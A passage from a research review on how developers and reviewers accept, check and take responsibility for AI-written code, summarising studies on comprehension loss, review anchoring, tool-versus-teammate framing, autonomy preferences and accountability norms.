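Camargo makes a similar point with a hypothetical university enrolment system. An LLM introduces a division by zero, a developer skims the change and approves it, and a student can't enrol. Knowing that the model wrote the faulty expression doesn't settle who should have caught it or who must restore the service. Camargo also notes that studies of how people feel about code they have just produced don't show how they would attribute that code after a failure.

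Students' feelings about their code follow the same pattern as those of Seo's participants. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 29 students who used ChatGPT with 26 who worked without AI. On average, the ChatGPT users considered 45% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 81% in the other group. Only two ChatGPT users claimed sole authorship, while half of the students without AI did.

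### Able to answer

Asking people questions about code is a more direct way to find out whether they can answer for it. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues did this with 69 people in *More Code, Less Understanding?*: 47 students, eight researchers and 14 professional developers. Each person did two programming tasks, one with any AI tools they liked and one without AI, and had up to 75 minutes for each. In one task they wrote a program or a set of tests from scratch, and in the other they changed existing code. The professionals, for example, wrote a program for managing a list of gift ideas and added features to the game Snake.

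After each task, the researchers used an OpenAI model to generate questions about the participant's code. Some were about where the code did a certain thing, and others were about how it worked or why the participant had chosen that approach. The researchers discarded questions that were meaningless or too easy, which left an average of 7.6 per task. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but couldn't use AI or the web. The researchers graded the answers without knowing which ones came from people who had used AI.

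| Median result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone: task completed, out of 100** | 84 | 35 |
| **Everyone: questions answered correctly** | 87.5% | 100% |
| **Bachelor's students: questions answered correctly** | 87% | 88% |
| **Master's students writing tests: task completed, out of 100** | 100 | 42.5 |
| **Master's students writing tests: questions answered correctly** | 67% | 100% |

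People got far more done with AI but could explain less of their work. The medians probably exaggerate the loss. After adjusting for the task, experience and other differences, Martin-Lopez and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the chance of a correct answer by about 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. The decline was statistically significant for open questions but not for questions about where something was in the code. Both declined, so the difference in significance doesn't prove that AI hurts one kind of answer more than the other. But open questions are closer to what a manager or client would ask.

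The worst result came from writing tests, the task where AI helped most. Master's students who used AI for it usually finished but then missed a third of the questions. Only 12 students did this task, about half of them with AI, so the exact figures are unreliable. Bachelor's students showed hardly any loss, which Martin-Lopez and colleagues attribute partly to tasks that left few design choices to ask about.

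A rough calculation shows why a small percentage matters. If the questions represent the whole program fairly, the typical AI user has 84 points' worth of working features and can explain about 74 of them, while the typical person without AI has 35 and can explain all 35. The AI user understands more working software in total, but she has also produced about 10 points' worth that she can't explain, and any of it might fail. A company that counts finished features will notice the increase long before it notices that some of the work is unexplained.

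This is the most direct evidence of an accountability gap behind accepted code, but it measures only what people know a few minutes after finishing. In practice, developers may be asked about their code six months later, when even someone who wrote every line has forgotten much of it. The gap could then be smaller, because both groups have to reread the code, or larger, because only one group ever worked through it. Martin-Lopez and colleagues also didn't log how participants used AI, so they can't distinguish those who studied the generated code from those who just ran it.

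For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 people, mostly freelance or professional developers, two tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half had a chat assistant that could write complete, correct solutions. The researchers watched screen recordings of the work, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those with the assistant scored on average 4.15 points lower out of 27 and didn't finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill people need most when they supervise an AI.

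Participants used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Four had it write all their code, and they averaged 39% on the quiz and 19.5 minutes on the task. Two others also had it write their code but then asked questions about it, and they averaged 86% and 24 minutes. Six people are too few to show that the questions caused the difference. They also chose their own way of working, so the two who asked questions may simply have been more curious. Still, the result suggests that a developer who lets the assistant write her code might close much of the knowledge gap by spending a few minutes on the code afterward.

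AI assistance can improve learning rather than reduce it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares Shen and Tamkin's result with an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised 211 people's scores on a later test without AI. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains when they no longer had it.

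The distinction between tools and agents does not easily explain these differences. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment used the same chat assistant, with the same authority to accept or reject its code, but ended up with very different knowledge. A person may delegate everything to an assistant they call a tool, or closely question one they call a teammate.

### Whether someone else can take over

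The person who accepted the code doesn't have to be the one who explains it, as long as someone else can understand it. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested how well other developers could work with such code. The study had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, developers added a feature to a small Java web application for finding recipes, with or without an AI assistant. In the second, 75 new developers each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it without AI.

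The developers who inherited AI-assisted code took a median of 136 minutes, and the others took 173. The difference was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. Code quality, measured by an automated score from 1 to 10, was nearly identical (8.49 for the AI-assisted code and 8.44 for the rest). The experiment found no evidence that AI assistance made code harder to maintain, but it couldn't rule out a delay of half an hour.

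Dropouts make the result less certain. Borg and colleagues set aside 225 developers for the second phase, and only 75 submitted a valid solution. Many people abandon long voluntary tasks for reasons unrelated to the code, but any developers who quit because they found the code confusing would be missing from the completion times.

The amount of code added with AI could also become a problem. In the first phase, nobody working without AI added more than 660 lines. One AI user added 10,788, about 90% of which were comments, tests and a large library. The resulting code had one of the highest quality scores in that phase, but quality was scored file by file, which doesn't measure how much more the next person has to read.

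If the main finding holds up, a company can recover some of the knowledge its developers didn't acquire when they accepted the code. Recovering enough to make one change took two or three hours in this experiment. A new maintainer can learn what the code does, but not why an agent chose sixty seconds if nobody discussed that choice.

Borg and colleagues ran their experiment in late 2024, before coding agents were common, and some of the AI users wrote much of their code themselves. Agents can produce a whole change that no developer has worked through, so the next person to work on the code may be the first to try to understand it.

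### What reviewers make of an AI label

Martin-Lopez and Borg studied what happened after people used AI. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) kept the code the same and varied what they told reviewers about its author. They asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review four short pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. For each piece, they randomly described the author as a junior or a very senior engineer, and the accompanying message said whether the author had used AI.

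The AI disclosure had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code or the author, how many comments they left, or whether they would recommend the author for a job. The author's job title did affect their ratings. Both junior and senior reviewers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when they thought a junior engineer had written it, and they considered the author less skilful.

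So names and titles can change how people judge code, but Butler and colleagues found no effect from the AI label. The most likely explanation is that reviewers learned little from the label, because almost all of them (97.8%) used AI to write code themselves. Some may also have missed the label. Feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 reviews with the label and seven of 236 without it, but the researchers didn't ask each reviewer whether they had noticed it.

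Butler and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company, where reviewers rated engineers who used AI as 9% less competent. The penalty practically vanished among reviewers who had adopted AI themselves, which fits the Microsoft result well. In a study by Huang and colleagues from before LLMs, engineers rejected code changes more often when the changes were labeled as machine-written.

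Huang's label presented the machine as a fully autonomous author, whereas Butler's disclosure presented a human author who had used AI and remained accountable for the code. Butler and colleagues suggest this may be one reason the two studies got different results. If so, the difference would support the tool-agent distinction. But the studies also differ in participants, date and the quality of the machines people had in mind, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of autonomy.

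Schilke and Reimann argue that people trust an autonomous AI more than a person who discloses using AI for the same task, because it is unclear whether the person or the AI is really acting. If they are right, using AI as a tool could make accountability less clear rather than clearer. Butler's reviewers showed no sign of distrusting AI users, but none of them judged work by an autonomous agent, so the experiment can't show which they would trust more.

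The experiment also did not measure acceptance directly, because reviewers gave ratings and comments but never decided whether to merge anything. The number of comments suggests that the label did not make reviewers much more or less careful, but a simple count gives ten remarks about variable names more weight than one remark about a serious bug.

### Reviewers who start from a machine's review

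Code reviewers increasingly receive an AI-generated review before they have looked at the code. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects them. Twenty-nine participants, all but one of them current professional developers, completed 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted problems. They did a third of the reviews without a prior review and a third starting from one by ChatGPT, using GPT-4. For the remaining third, they started from a review that identified every planted problem, which the researchers told them a machine had generated.

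ChatGPT found an average of 42% of the planted problems in its reviews. Developers who started from these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers who started without one. The developers who were given reviews therefore barely improved on them. If they had kept ChatGPT's findings and found half of the remaining problems themselves, they would have reached about 71%, though that estimate may be too high because the problems ChatGPT missed may have been harder to find than the others.

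This may be because developers with an automated review mostly commented on the lines it mentioned, while those who worked alone commented on many different places in the code. Psychologists call this anchoring, when a starting point limits later judgement. The code reviewers seem to have made the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students, although they had no joystick to distract them and no ten-second deadline.

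The automated reviews didn't save time either. Reviews took an average of 42 minutes from scratch, 56 with ChatGPT's comments and 57 with the complete list of problems. These differences weren't statistically significant, though 24 reviews in each condition may have been too few to detect a real difference. The comments in the complete list were all correct, but developers still had to read each one and compare it with the code. They weren't more confident in their reviews afterwards, either.

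Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code before they see the machine's comments. This would keep the two checks more independent, though it wouldn't save any time. Today's models find more problems than GPT-4 did, which should raise the total that reviewers report. But reviewers could also have less reason to look elsewhere, so they might be even less likely to find the remaining problems.

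Newer research hasn't settled this. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a trial at a company of two AI tools, one that led the review and one that reviewers could question. The trial looked at how developers perceived and used the tools, so it doesn't show how many bugs they missed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) still listed automation bias among reviewers of AI-written pull requests as a subject for future controlled studies.

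Replacing the human reviewer with another AI doesn't remove the problem. According to *Counting the Bandages* (2026), misleading information attached to a code change also made LLM reviewers detect fewer defects. Removing the information restored detection, but warning the models about it didn't. The on-screen reminder in Skitka's experiment was also ineffective.

### What it costs to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that over-reliance on AI is partly a choice, because people weigh the time and skill that checking takes against what they stand to gain. On this view, people over-rely less when checking is easier, and a reviewer who skips a check may be neither lazy nor unduly trusting of the AI.

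A simple formula expresses the choice. Let *p* be the chance that a change contains a serious error, *d* the chance that checking would reveal it, *L* the loss if it gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that AI-written code contains an error that would cause her ten hours of extra work, and that checking would catch it 60% of the time. Checking is then worth up to 18 minutes of her time. She should read a three-line fix if that takes two minutes, but skip forty files that would take two hours if she thinks the risk is the same. She trusts the AI equally in both cases, so someone who observed only her behaviour could easily mistake a difference in reading time for a difference in trust.

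A role name could affect the formula through *p* or *L*. If "teammate" makes a reviewer think an agent is more competent than it is, her estimate of *p* falls and she checks less. *Counting the Bandages* reaches the same conclusion with a more general model, in which a reviewer who overrates whoever drafted the work checks less and lets more errors through. If the name makes her feel that somebody else will answer for mistakes, *L* falls, because she no longer expects to bear the loss. Holding her accountable for accuracy raises *L* again. But accountability can't help a marketer check code she can't read, because her *d* is close to zero whatever the consequences.

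Developers can also accept first and check later. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers ultimately kept only 52% of AI suggestions. Accepting a suggestion to see how it looks in place can be sensible, but undoing a merge takes much more work than removing a suggestion.

If checking everything takes too much work, a team might decide to stop reviewing an agent's work on some routine task. *Counting the Bandages* suggests that the team should first check about 3/*q* outputs of that kind and find no errors, where *q* is the highest acceptable error rate. For a limit of 1%, that means 300 clean checks in a row. An agent that made errors 1% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing (0.99 to the 300th power). Few teams are likely to have 300 comparable changes to check, and the count arguably has to start again whenever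 the vendor replaces the model.

Tests can greatly reduce the work of checking, because a computer can run thousands of them while the reviewer does something else. Their value depends on where the expected results come from. An agent that wrote the theatre's sixty-second rule might also write a test that makes two identical payments and confirms that the site ignores the second. The test would pass, but the customer buying a ticket for a friend would still lose her order. Camargo warns against deriving every expected result from the generated code, because the code would then be checked against itself.

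A better test starts from what customers need to do, which is to buy one ticket, immediately buy another, and end up with both. Thinking of this test takes more knowledge of the theatre than of programming, so the theatre's manager could describe it in a sentence, even if a developer had to turn it into code. Tests like this can therefore change who is able to check the code, which matters for designers and others who accept code without reading it.

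Small changes take less time to check individually, but splitting up a large change doesn't automatically make checking more worthwhile. If a change one-tenth the size has one-tenth the risk and takes one-tenth as long to read, the balance between risk and reading time stays the same. Splitting helps when the difficulty of checking grows faster than the size of the change, for instance because a reviewer has to keep track of how forty files affect one another. It also lets her spend twenty minutes on a change to the payment rule and two on a change to the page's colours, which is difficult when both arrive in the same pull request. However, she may find it harder to spot an error in how two small changes interact if she reads them on different days.

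Explanations make code review easier only when they are easier to check than the code itself. The complete reviews in Tufano's experiment were not, and developers spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments when they had one, compared with 12 when they wrote their own from scratch. A useful explanation of the payment fix might be a single sentence: "This ignores a second payment of the same amount from the same customer within sixty seconds." Someone who knows how people buy theatre tickets could spot the problem immediately. Three paragraphs on how the agent had organised the code would take longer to read and might omit the sixty-second rule.

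## What developers and designers say in interviews and surveys

In *To LLM, or Not to LLM*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) interviewed 33 designers, user-experience (UX) researchers, software engineers and AI engineers at three large technology companies about deciding whether to use an LLM in their work. These interviews are the most direct source for the claim that people accept an LLM more readily as a tool because it stays clear who is accountable for the result.

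### Who owns the outcome

Each interview lasted about an hour, and the interviewers did not bring up tools or teammates themselves. They asked participants to describe real cases in which a team had considered, used, restricted or set aside an LLM. The researchers then compared the cases and built categories from what people had told them, an approach called grounded theory. Fifteen participants gave a second interview, in which they read summaries of the patterns so far and compared them with their own work. The result was a table of five dimensions, which reads roughly as follows:

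| | LLM as a tool | LLM as a teammate |
|---|---|---|
| **Decision authority** | People lead; the LLM suggests or drafts | Shared or hard to see; the LLM contributes to judgements |
| **Ownership of accountability** | Clearly a person's, and that person can justify the result | Spread out or disputed |
| **Oversight** | Explicit reviews, checkpoints and limits | Hard to formalise or enforce |
| **Interpretation of errors** | A limitation of the tool, or misuse | Unclear who is responsible |
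| **Acceptability to the organisation** | Often fits existing rules | Often disputed or delayed |

When participants found an LLM acceptable, they mostly described it as a tool. One software engineer said, "If it's suggesting things and I'm still deciding, that feels fine." Participants hesitated when an LLM was supposed to contribute to the reasoning. Some teams delayed, restricted or avoided systems they considered technically capable because they couldn't establish who would be accountable for the outcome. A UX researcher said that once an LLM feels like a collaborator, "it's not obvious who owns the outcome anymore".

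Exploratory work was the exception. Participants liked having an LLM as a thinking partner for brainstorming and early design, provided the final judgement clearly belonged to a person. The exception is limited, because ideas in a brainstorm haven't taken effect yet. A designer who gets twenty layout ideas from an LLM and then sketches her own hasn't accepted any of the twenty. She accepts a layout when she hands it to the client, and by that stage these participants wanted a person in charge again.

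### How much of the finding is in the definition

Vishwarupe and colleagues define a tool as an LLM "under clear human control" and a teammate as one with "shared or ambiguous agency". Given those definitions, we would expect accountability to be clearer for tools. The claim that people accept tools because accountability is clear is also nearly circular, because clear ownership and acceptability to the organisation are two of the five dimensions of tool framing.

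The interview guide includes questions about who was ultimately responsible and how people checked and justified the LLM's outputs, so responsibility was bound to come up. But the finding isn't completely circular. Participants could have treated responsibility as a side issue and explained their decisions by accuracy, price or data protection, and they didn't.

A proper test would separately measure what people call the LLM, what it may do without approval, and whether they accept its work. In these interviews, all three change together. One AI engineer said, "The breakthrough wasn't making the model better. It was making the role clearer." Yet teams made the role clearer by narrowing the LLM's task, adding reviews or reorganising the workflow. Each of these steps affects how much authority the LLM has or how easy its work is to check. If the theatre's developers restrict their agent to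 the payment page, require approval for every change and only then start calling it a tool, the new name doesn't explain why they accept its work.

Participants in the interviews talked about whether to build an LLM into a product or a way of working, which is also a different kind of acceptance from pressing Tab or merging a change. A team can welcome an LLM as a tool and still throw away half of what it produces. Vishwarupe and colleagues don't claim otherwise, since they wanted to explain how practitioners reason, not "predict usage outcomes". They don't report how many participants held each view, and they didn't go back after a failure to find out whether the person who was supposed to answer for it could do so.

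One of their diagrams plots the LLM's agency on one axis and the clarity of accountability on the other. It is more useful for this question than the table because it allows for an LLM that does a great deal while somebody is still clearly accountable for it. The tool-agent distinction treats the two axes as one, so it hides that possibility.

### Forgiving a colleague, giving up on a tool

Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk (2025), in *AI in Software Engineering*, found what looks like the opposite effect. All three work for JetBrains, which makes software for programmers. They returned to 38 interviews from spring 2024 in which programmers had defined AI in their own words. About 80% called it a machine, software or a tool. The other 20%, roughly eight people, used words such as "colleague", "companion" or "assistant".

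The programmers who saw the LLM as a tool held it to stricter technical standards. They expected it to rarely make things up, match their code style and be up to date with current versions, and they were more likely to stop using it if it didn't. Those who saw it as a teammate put up with more, as they would with a human colleague. This differs from the other set of interviews, where teammate framing made people hesitate.

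The two findings can both be true because they concern different decisions. The designers and engineers in the first study were deciding whether to adopt an LLM, and they had to defend that decision to their organisation. The programmers in the second study were already using AI and were deciding whether to continue after it had failed them. Teammate framing might therefore make organisations adopt fewer LLMs but make people who work with one more tolerant of its failures. Anyone who studied only LLMs already in use would then observe this tolerance without seeing the reluctance to adopt them.

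The word "teammate" also means different things in the two studies. The JetBrains researchers based it on the words a programmer chose, while Vishwarupe and colleagues based it mostly on how people had divided up authority. If a programmer calls her assistant a colleague but rewrites every line it suggests, the assistant would count as a teammate in the JetBrains study and arguably as a tool in the other.

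The evidence for forgiveness is limited, though, because it comes from about eight people who weren't assigned a way of thinking about AI. Someone who already likes an assistant may both excuse its mistakes and call it a colleague. Forgiveness also isn't clearly desirable. When a programmer gives up on a tool after it invents three functions, that may be disuse, or she may have correctly judged the tool unreliable.

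Zakharov and colleagues then surveyed 102 people in January 2025 and let them choose as many roles for AI as they liked. "Assistant" got 70 votes and "tool" got 69, so at least 37 people must have chosen both, even though the researchers had counted "assistant" as a human-like word in the interviews. Among the roles that tended to go together, the researchers found a group of support roles (assistant, reference guide, tool) and a group of expert roles (problem solver, advisor, reviewer). That looks more like a division between helping and judging than one between tools and teammates.

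People who chose more roles for AI also rated it as more useful (a correlation of 0.59) and easier to use (0.56). Both the support roles and the expert roles went with higher usefulness ratings, so neither way of seeing AI had a clear advantage. Part of this may reflect general enthusiasm, since people with a high opinion of AI will probably choose more roles. Ratings of usefulness and ease of use correlated at 0.94, which suggests that many respondents were giving their overall opinion of AI in both. None of these measures records what anyone did with a particular piece of output.

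*From Teacher to Colleague* (Zakharov, Koshchenko and Sergeyuk, 2025), a larger companion survey, analysed the roles that 3,380 developers chose to describe AI. More experienced developers were more likely to call it a junior colleague, a content generator or none of the listed roles, while less experienced ones were more likely to call it a teacher. Experience made no detectable difference to whether they called it a tool. The results show another weakness in the word "teammate", which can cover both a junior colleague and a teacher. People check a junior colleague's work but tend to follow a teacher's advice, so two developers can both humanise the same assistant and draw opposite conclusions about how closely to read its code.

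Calling AI a tool also doesn't settle whether developers accept its output. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided*, Santos, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos (2025) surveyed 131 professionals. Most used LLMs as aids, changing the generated code, asking for explanations or looking for ideas while writing code themselves. Only a minority copied code in unchanged.

### Where Microsoft developers draw the line

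Asking people how much an AI may do avoids some of the problems with the names "tool" and "agent". Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *You Shall Not Pass!*, a survey of 448 professional developers at Microsoft. The developers first rated their work tasks on how valuable each one was, how much they identified with it, how accountable they felt for its outcome and how demanding it was. They then described in their own words where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years and what they did not want it to handle.

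The researchers split these answers by task, which gave 1,535 responses. They coded each response on Endsley and Kiris's five-level scale as the highest level of automation the developer would tolerate. Three LLMs from different companies did the coding by majority vote, using a fixed set of rules. Two researchers then recoded the answers of 67 participants by hand and agreed closely with the LLMs.

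In 74% of responses, developers stopped at or below level 3, where the AI may produce the work but a developer must approve it before it takes effect. Another 10% accepted level 4, where the developer can veto the AI's decision but needn't approve it, and 16% accepted full automation. This is the best support so far for the prediction that acceptance falls as decision authority moves to the AI. The biggest concern is that the responses describe what developers want, and a developer who wants to approve every change may still approve changes without checking them. The level 4 figure may also be low partly because few people who are asked an open question about AI will think to write about an optional veto.

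The sample is also a little odd. The researchers invited 8,000 developers, got 1,193 responses, and dropped 412 people whose written answers had no usable content. The final sample was 448 developers who gave usable written answers about AI and worked at a company that sells it.

### What accountability predicts

Choudhuri and colleagues expected developers to hand over less work to AI when they felt more accountable for a task. They found this at one of the two boundaries, the action boundary between an AI that suggests and an AI that produces the work. One might expect the opposite if clear accountability makes people accept AI output.

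The reported odds ratio is 0.82, which means that when a developer feels one standard deviation more accountable for a task, the odds that she will let AI produce the work are 0.82 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. If she starts at 60%, a difference of one standard deviation, which is fairly ordinary, lowers the odds to 1.23, or a chance of about 55%. A difference of two standard deviations lowers the chance to about 50%. The effect is noticeable across hundreds of people but would be hard to spot in one team.

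The table gives the odds ratios for all four ratings at both boundaries, with 95% confidence intervals. A ratio below 1 means developers were less willing to cross that boundary, and an interval that includes 1 means the data are compatible with no effect.

| | Letting AI produce the work, subject to approval | Letting AI decide, subject to a veto |
|---|---|---|
| **Accountability** | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.98) | 0.91 (0.76 to 1.09) |
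| **Identity** | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.07) | 0.78 (0.64 to 0.95) |
| **Demand** | 0.97 (0.83 to 1.14) | 1.20 (1.05 to 1.42) |
| **Value** | 0.95 (0.79 to 1.13) | 1.05 (0.87 to 1.27) |

Accountability had no significant effect at the decision-making boundary. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that accountability determines whether developers let AI act, while identity and demand determine whether they let it act without approval. I would put less weight on this contrast than they do, because the two intervals for accountability overlap for most of their length and the true effect could easily be the same at both boundaries. Accountability also had no significant effect in their model of all five levels together. Of the four ratings, only identity had one, with developers keeping more control over work they saw as their own.

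One developer said she would limit AI to suggestions in code review because "marking my approval puts my name on it". Knowing exactly who was accountable gave her a reason to accept less. Her view is consistent with the interviews with designers and engineers, who accepted LLMs when they kept the decisions themselves. But it suggests that clear accountability alone won't make people accept more, and that those participants may have been reassured by the control that came with accountability, not by accountability itself.

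The survey measured how accountable developers felt, using a single question per task. A developer may feel little accountability for a routine script, even though her manager will certainly ask her about it if it deletes a database.

### Design work and coding

Developers accepted less AI autonomy in design and planning than in development. The typical response was level 3 for development and level 2, where the AI only suggests, for design and planning. The odds ratio for accepting more autonomy in design and planning was 0.42 compared with development, so if half of the responses about development went beyond a given level of autonomy, only about 30% of those about design and planning would.

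Participants described design mistakes as hard to reverse. One wrote, "AI can support but shouldn't lead, as misalignment here can derail entire projects." Tests may catch a mistake in a function the same afternoon, but a mistake in the requirements may not show up until the customer sees the product. Participants were more open to AI in testing and other quality work (odds ratio 1.67), and Choudhuri and colleagues suggest this is because checking is already part of that job. They resisted AI most in mentoring, communication and learning (0.33), which are hard to check and which they also wanted to keep for themselves.

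"Design" in this survey means system design, requirements and project planning by software developers, so the result doesn't reflect the opinions of people who design layouts and logos. The result still fits what the designers and engineers in the earlier interviews said about brainstorming. They were happy for an LLM to contribute ideas but wanted a person to choose among them, which is level 2 on the scale. They also described the LLM as a teammate when it did this, so the friendliest name went with one of the lowest levels of authority. We would expect the opposite if "teammate" simply meant an AI with more power.

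### People differ more than tasks do

Even together, the influences that Choudhuri and colleagues measured explain little of the variation in how much autonomy developers accept. The four task ratings, the kind of work, and each developer's experience, appetite for risk and love of technology account for 7% of it (marginal R-squared 0.07). The share rises to 49% when the model also takes account of which developer gave the answer (conditional R-squared 0.49).

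Most of what the model can explain therefore comes from some developers consistently accepting more than others, for reasons the researchers didn't measure. A company trying to predict whether a new developer will let an agent merge changes unless she objects would learn very little from her role, experience and sense of accountability, and a good deal more from asking how much she would delegate on a couple of other tasks. The pattern was much the same at each boundary, with marginal values of 0.10 and 0.07 and conditional values of 0.57 and 0.54.

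Some of this consistency may come from the method. A single written answer could produce several of the 1,535 responses, so a developer who wrote one sweeping sentence about AI taking over her work would have looked very consistent. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *From Delegation to Action Approval* by asking 203 users of coding agents to rate the autonomy they already gave their agents in each of 11 activities. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation and differences between activities for 2.1%. The order of activities was familiar, with testing near the top (53% gave agents high autonomy) and planning at the bottom (34%).

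Neither group of researchers asked participants what they called their AI, so we don't know whether the unexplained differences between people are related to seeing it as a tool or a teammate. Those differences could equally come from a bad experience, such as a deleted folder, or from a manager who counts merged changes. Of the factors measured at Microsoft, experience with AI and tolerance for risk were both associated with accepting more.

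### What reviewers want from an AI-written pull request

Reviewers usually have no say in whether the author used an agent, but they have to decide whether to accept the result. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* reports a survey of 239 people in 31 countries with code review experience, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The researchers described eight kinds of change, all of which had passed their automated checks, and asked how likely reviewers were to accept each without asking for more explanation. Everyone answered first for human-written changes and then for AI-written ones. The table gives the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely".

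| Kind of change | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-risk cleanup** | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| **Documentation** | 85.4 | 66.9 |
| **New tests** | 79.5 | 61.5 |
| **Refactoring with no change in behaviour** | 52.3 | 19.7 |
| **Performance** | 23.0 | 12.1 |
| **Code that runs several operations at once** | 12.1 | 11.3 |
| **Complex new features** | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| **Login and security** | 8.4 | 5.4 |

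The largest gap is for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Passing tests can't establish that behaviour is unchanged, because tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A reviewer who approves a colleague's refactoring without checking it closely is therefore partly trusting the colleague, which is reasonable if the colleague understands the code and will have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. Nobody is answerable for an agent's assurance that behaviour is unchanged until a person adopts it. If this explanation is right, accountability partly replaces checking, because reviewers can read less closely when someone they can question has already promised that the change is safe. Reviewers had little such trust to lose for login and security changes, since hardly anyone would accept them unexplained from a person either.

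The gaps probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. The question about AI-written changes always came second, which invites comparison, and its wording put more emphasis on human explanation, so the researchers call the differences upper bounds. In Butler and colleagues' experiment, disclosing AI use made no detectable difference to reviewers' ratings. But those reviewers read actual code by a human author, while the people in this survey judged pull requests in the abstract and understood them to be largely the AI's work.

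Respondents could also choose from a list of conditions they apply before reviewing an AI-written pull request. Two thirds (66.5%) wanted the automated checks to pass, and 56.9% wanted a clear description of the change's purpose. Fewer wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code (41.8%) or an explicit statement of ownership (32.2%). Only 19.2% applied the same criteria whoever wrote the code. The most common reasons for putting off a review were a vague AI-generated description, a very large change that nobody had split up, and missing tests.

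Ownership ranked below two conditions that make a change easier to check, which suggests that clear accountability is not the main thing that makes AI output acceptable. The researchers supplied the options, though, and passing tests is such a basic requirement that many people would tick it for any change. Even so, reviewers seem to want both a way to check the change and a person to ask about it, and they mention the first more often.

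When reviewers did talk about people, they focused on what the person could explain. One wrote, "I am reviewing the submitter's work, not the model's output". Before reviewing a change that a newcomer seemed to have pasted in from an AI, 55.6% would ask the newcomer to show that they understood it, while 12.6% would close work that appeared to be unedited AI output. A professional response to early feedback was rated highly influential by 82.4%, compared with 23.4% for an impressive GitHub profile. These reviewers were testing for something close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

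Such a test depends on the reviewer having time to ask questions. In the same survey, 57.7% reported a moderate or significant increase in pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

### Willing to answer for code they haven't read

Developers who work closely with agents seem clear about who should answer for the code. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, surveyed 242 people, most of them in Germany, in August and September 2026. Respondents allocated 19 kinds of task to the human, the agent or both. Agent users shared two tasks with the agent, one of them related to planning, that prominent early adopters had kept for themselves in 2025. Yet both users and non-users overwhelmingly agreed that developers must be held accountable for the agent's mistakes.

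These developers collaborate with agents on more and more of the work but show no doubt that humans are responsible for it, which is some evidence against the claim that treating AI as a teammate blurs accountability. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) reports the same attitude in online discussions of low-quality AI code, where developers widely endorsed the norm "It's not AI's code, it's my code", and says that some organisations had made it a rule.

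But a norm about developers in general doesn't identify which one is accountable when several people have accepted the same change. People who accept ownership also disagree about what it requires. In the blogs that Ververs and colleagues analysed, Simon Willison took ownership to mean delivering code he had proven to work, while Peter Steinberger kept control of the architecture and checked the rest selectively.

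Fewer people thoroughly read AI-written code than accept responsibility for it. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (Latif, Raihan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh who used AI coding assistants, most of them software engineers. Only 25.0% thoroughly read every line before running the code. Another 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. About one in nine people with up to seven years of programming experience read every line, compared with about half of those with eight years or more.

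People who said they read AI code more carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53) and were less likely to feel that the code wasn't theirs (−0.46). These are all self-reports from one questionnaire, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may answer every question accordingly. Even careful readers miss bugs, since 99.1% of respondents said they had at some point accepted AI code in which they later found a subtle bug.

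The share of developers who count as careful reviewers depends heavily on the survey question. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all agent-written code, and 69% agreed that reading line by line couldn't keep up with what agents produce. The 52% is about twice the share of respondents in Bangladesh who said they read every line.

Developers who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably careful about approving agents' actions. Agents ask permission for actions such as opening files or connecting to other services, which can do damage that never shows up in the code. Of the careful code reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference too small to mean much. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to look less closely when the agents did ask permission. Developers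 who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who didn't (70% compared with 43%), even after the researchers accounted for how much people used agents.

One of the 14 developers whom Latif and colleagues observed at work said he was keeping code he doubted because he had already paid to generate it, and that he would fix any bugs later. A survey respondent merged a change after only skimming it because the model had summarised it so confidently: "The confident tone did the reviewing for me". A count of accepted changes would include both as approvals, although only the second developer had been persuaded.

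Choudhuri and colleagues recommend that developers be accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for what they shipped. Under that rule, the first developer would have to defend keeping code he doubted, even if it ran. A reviewer can enforce something like this rule by asking developers to explain their code. Another respondent in Bangladesh, who had relied on AI in her first month on a job, said that "in code review I couldn't answer why the code was structured that way". The code worked, but she had to go back and learn it.

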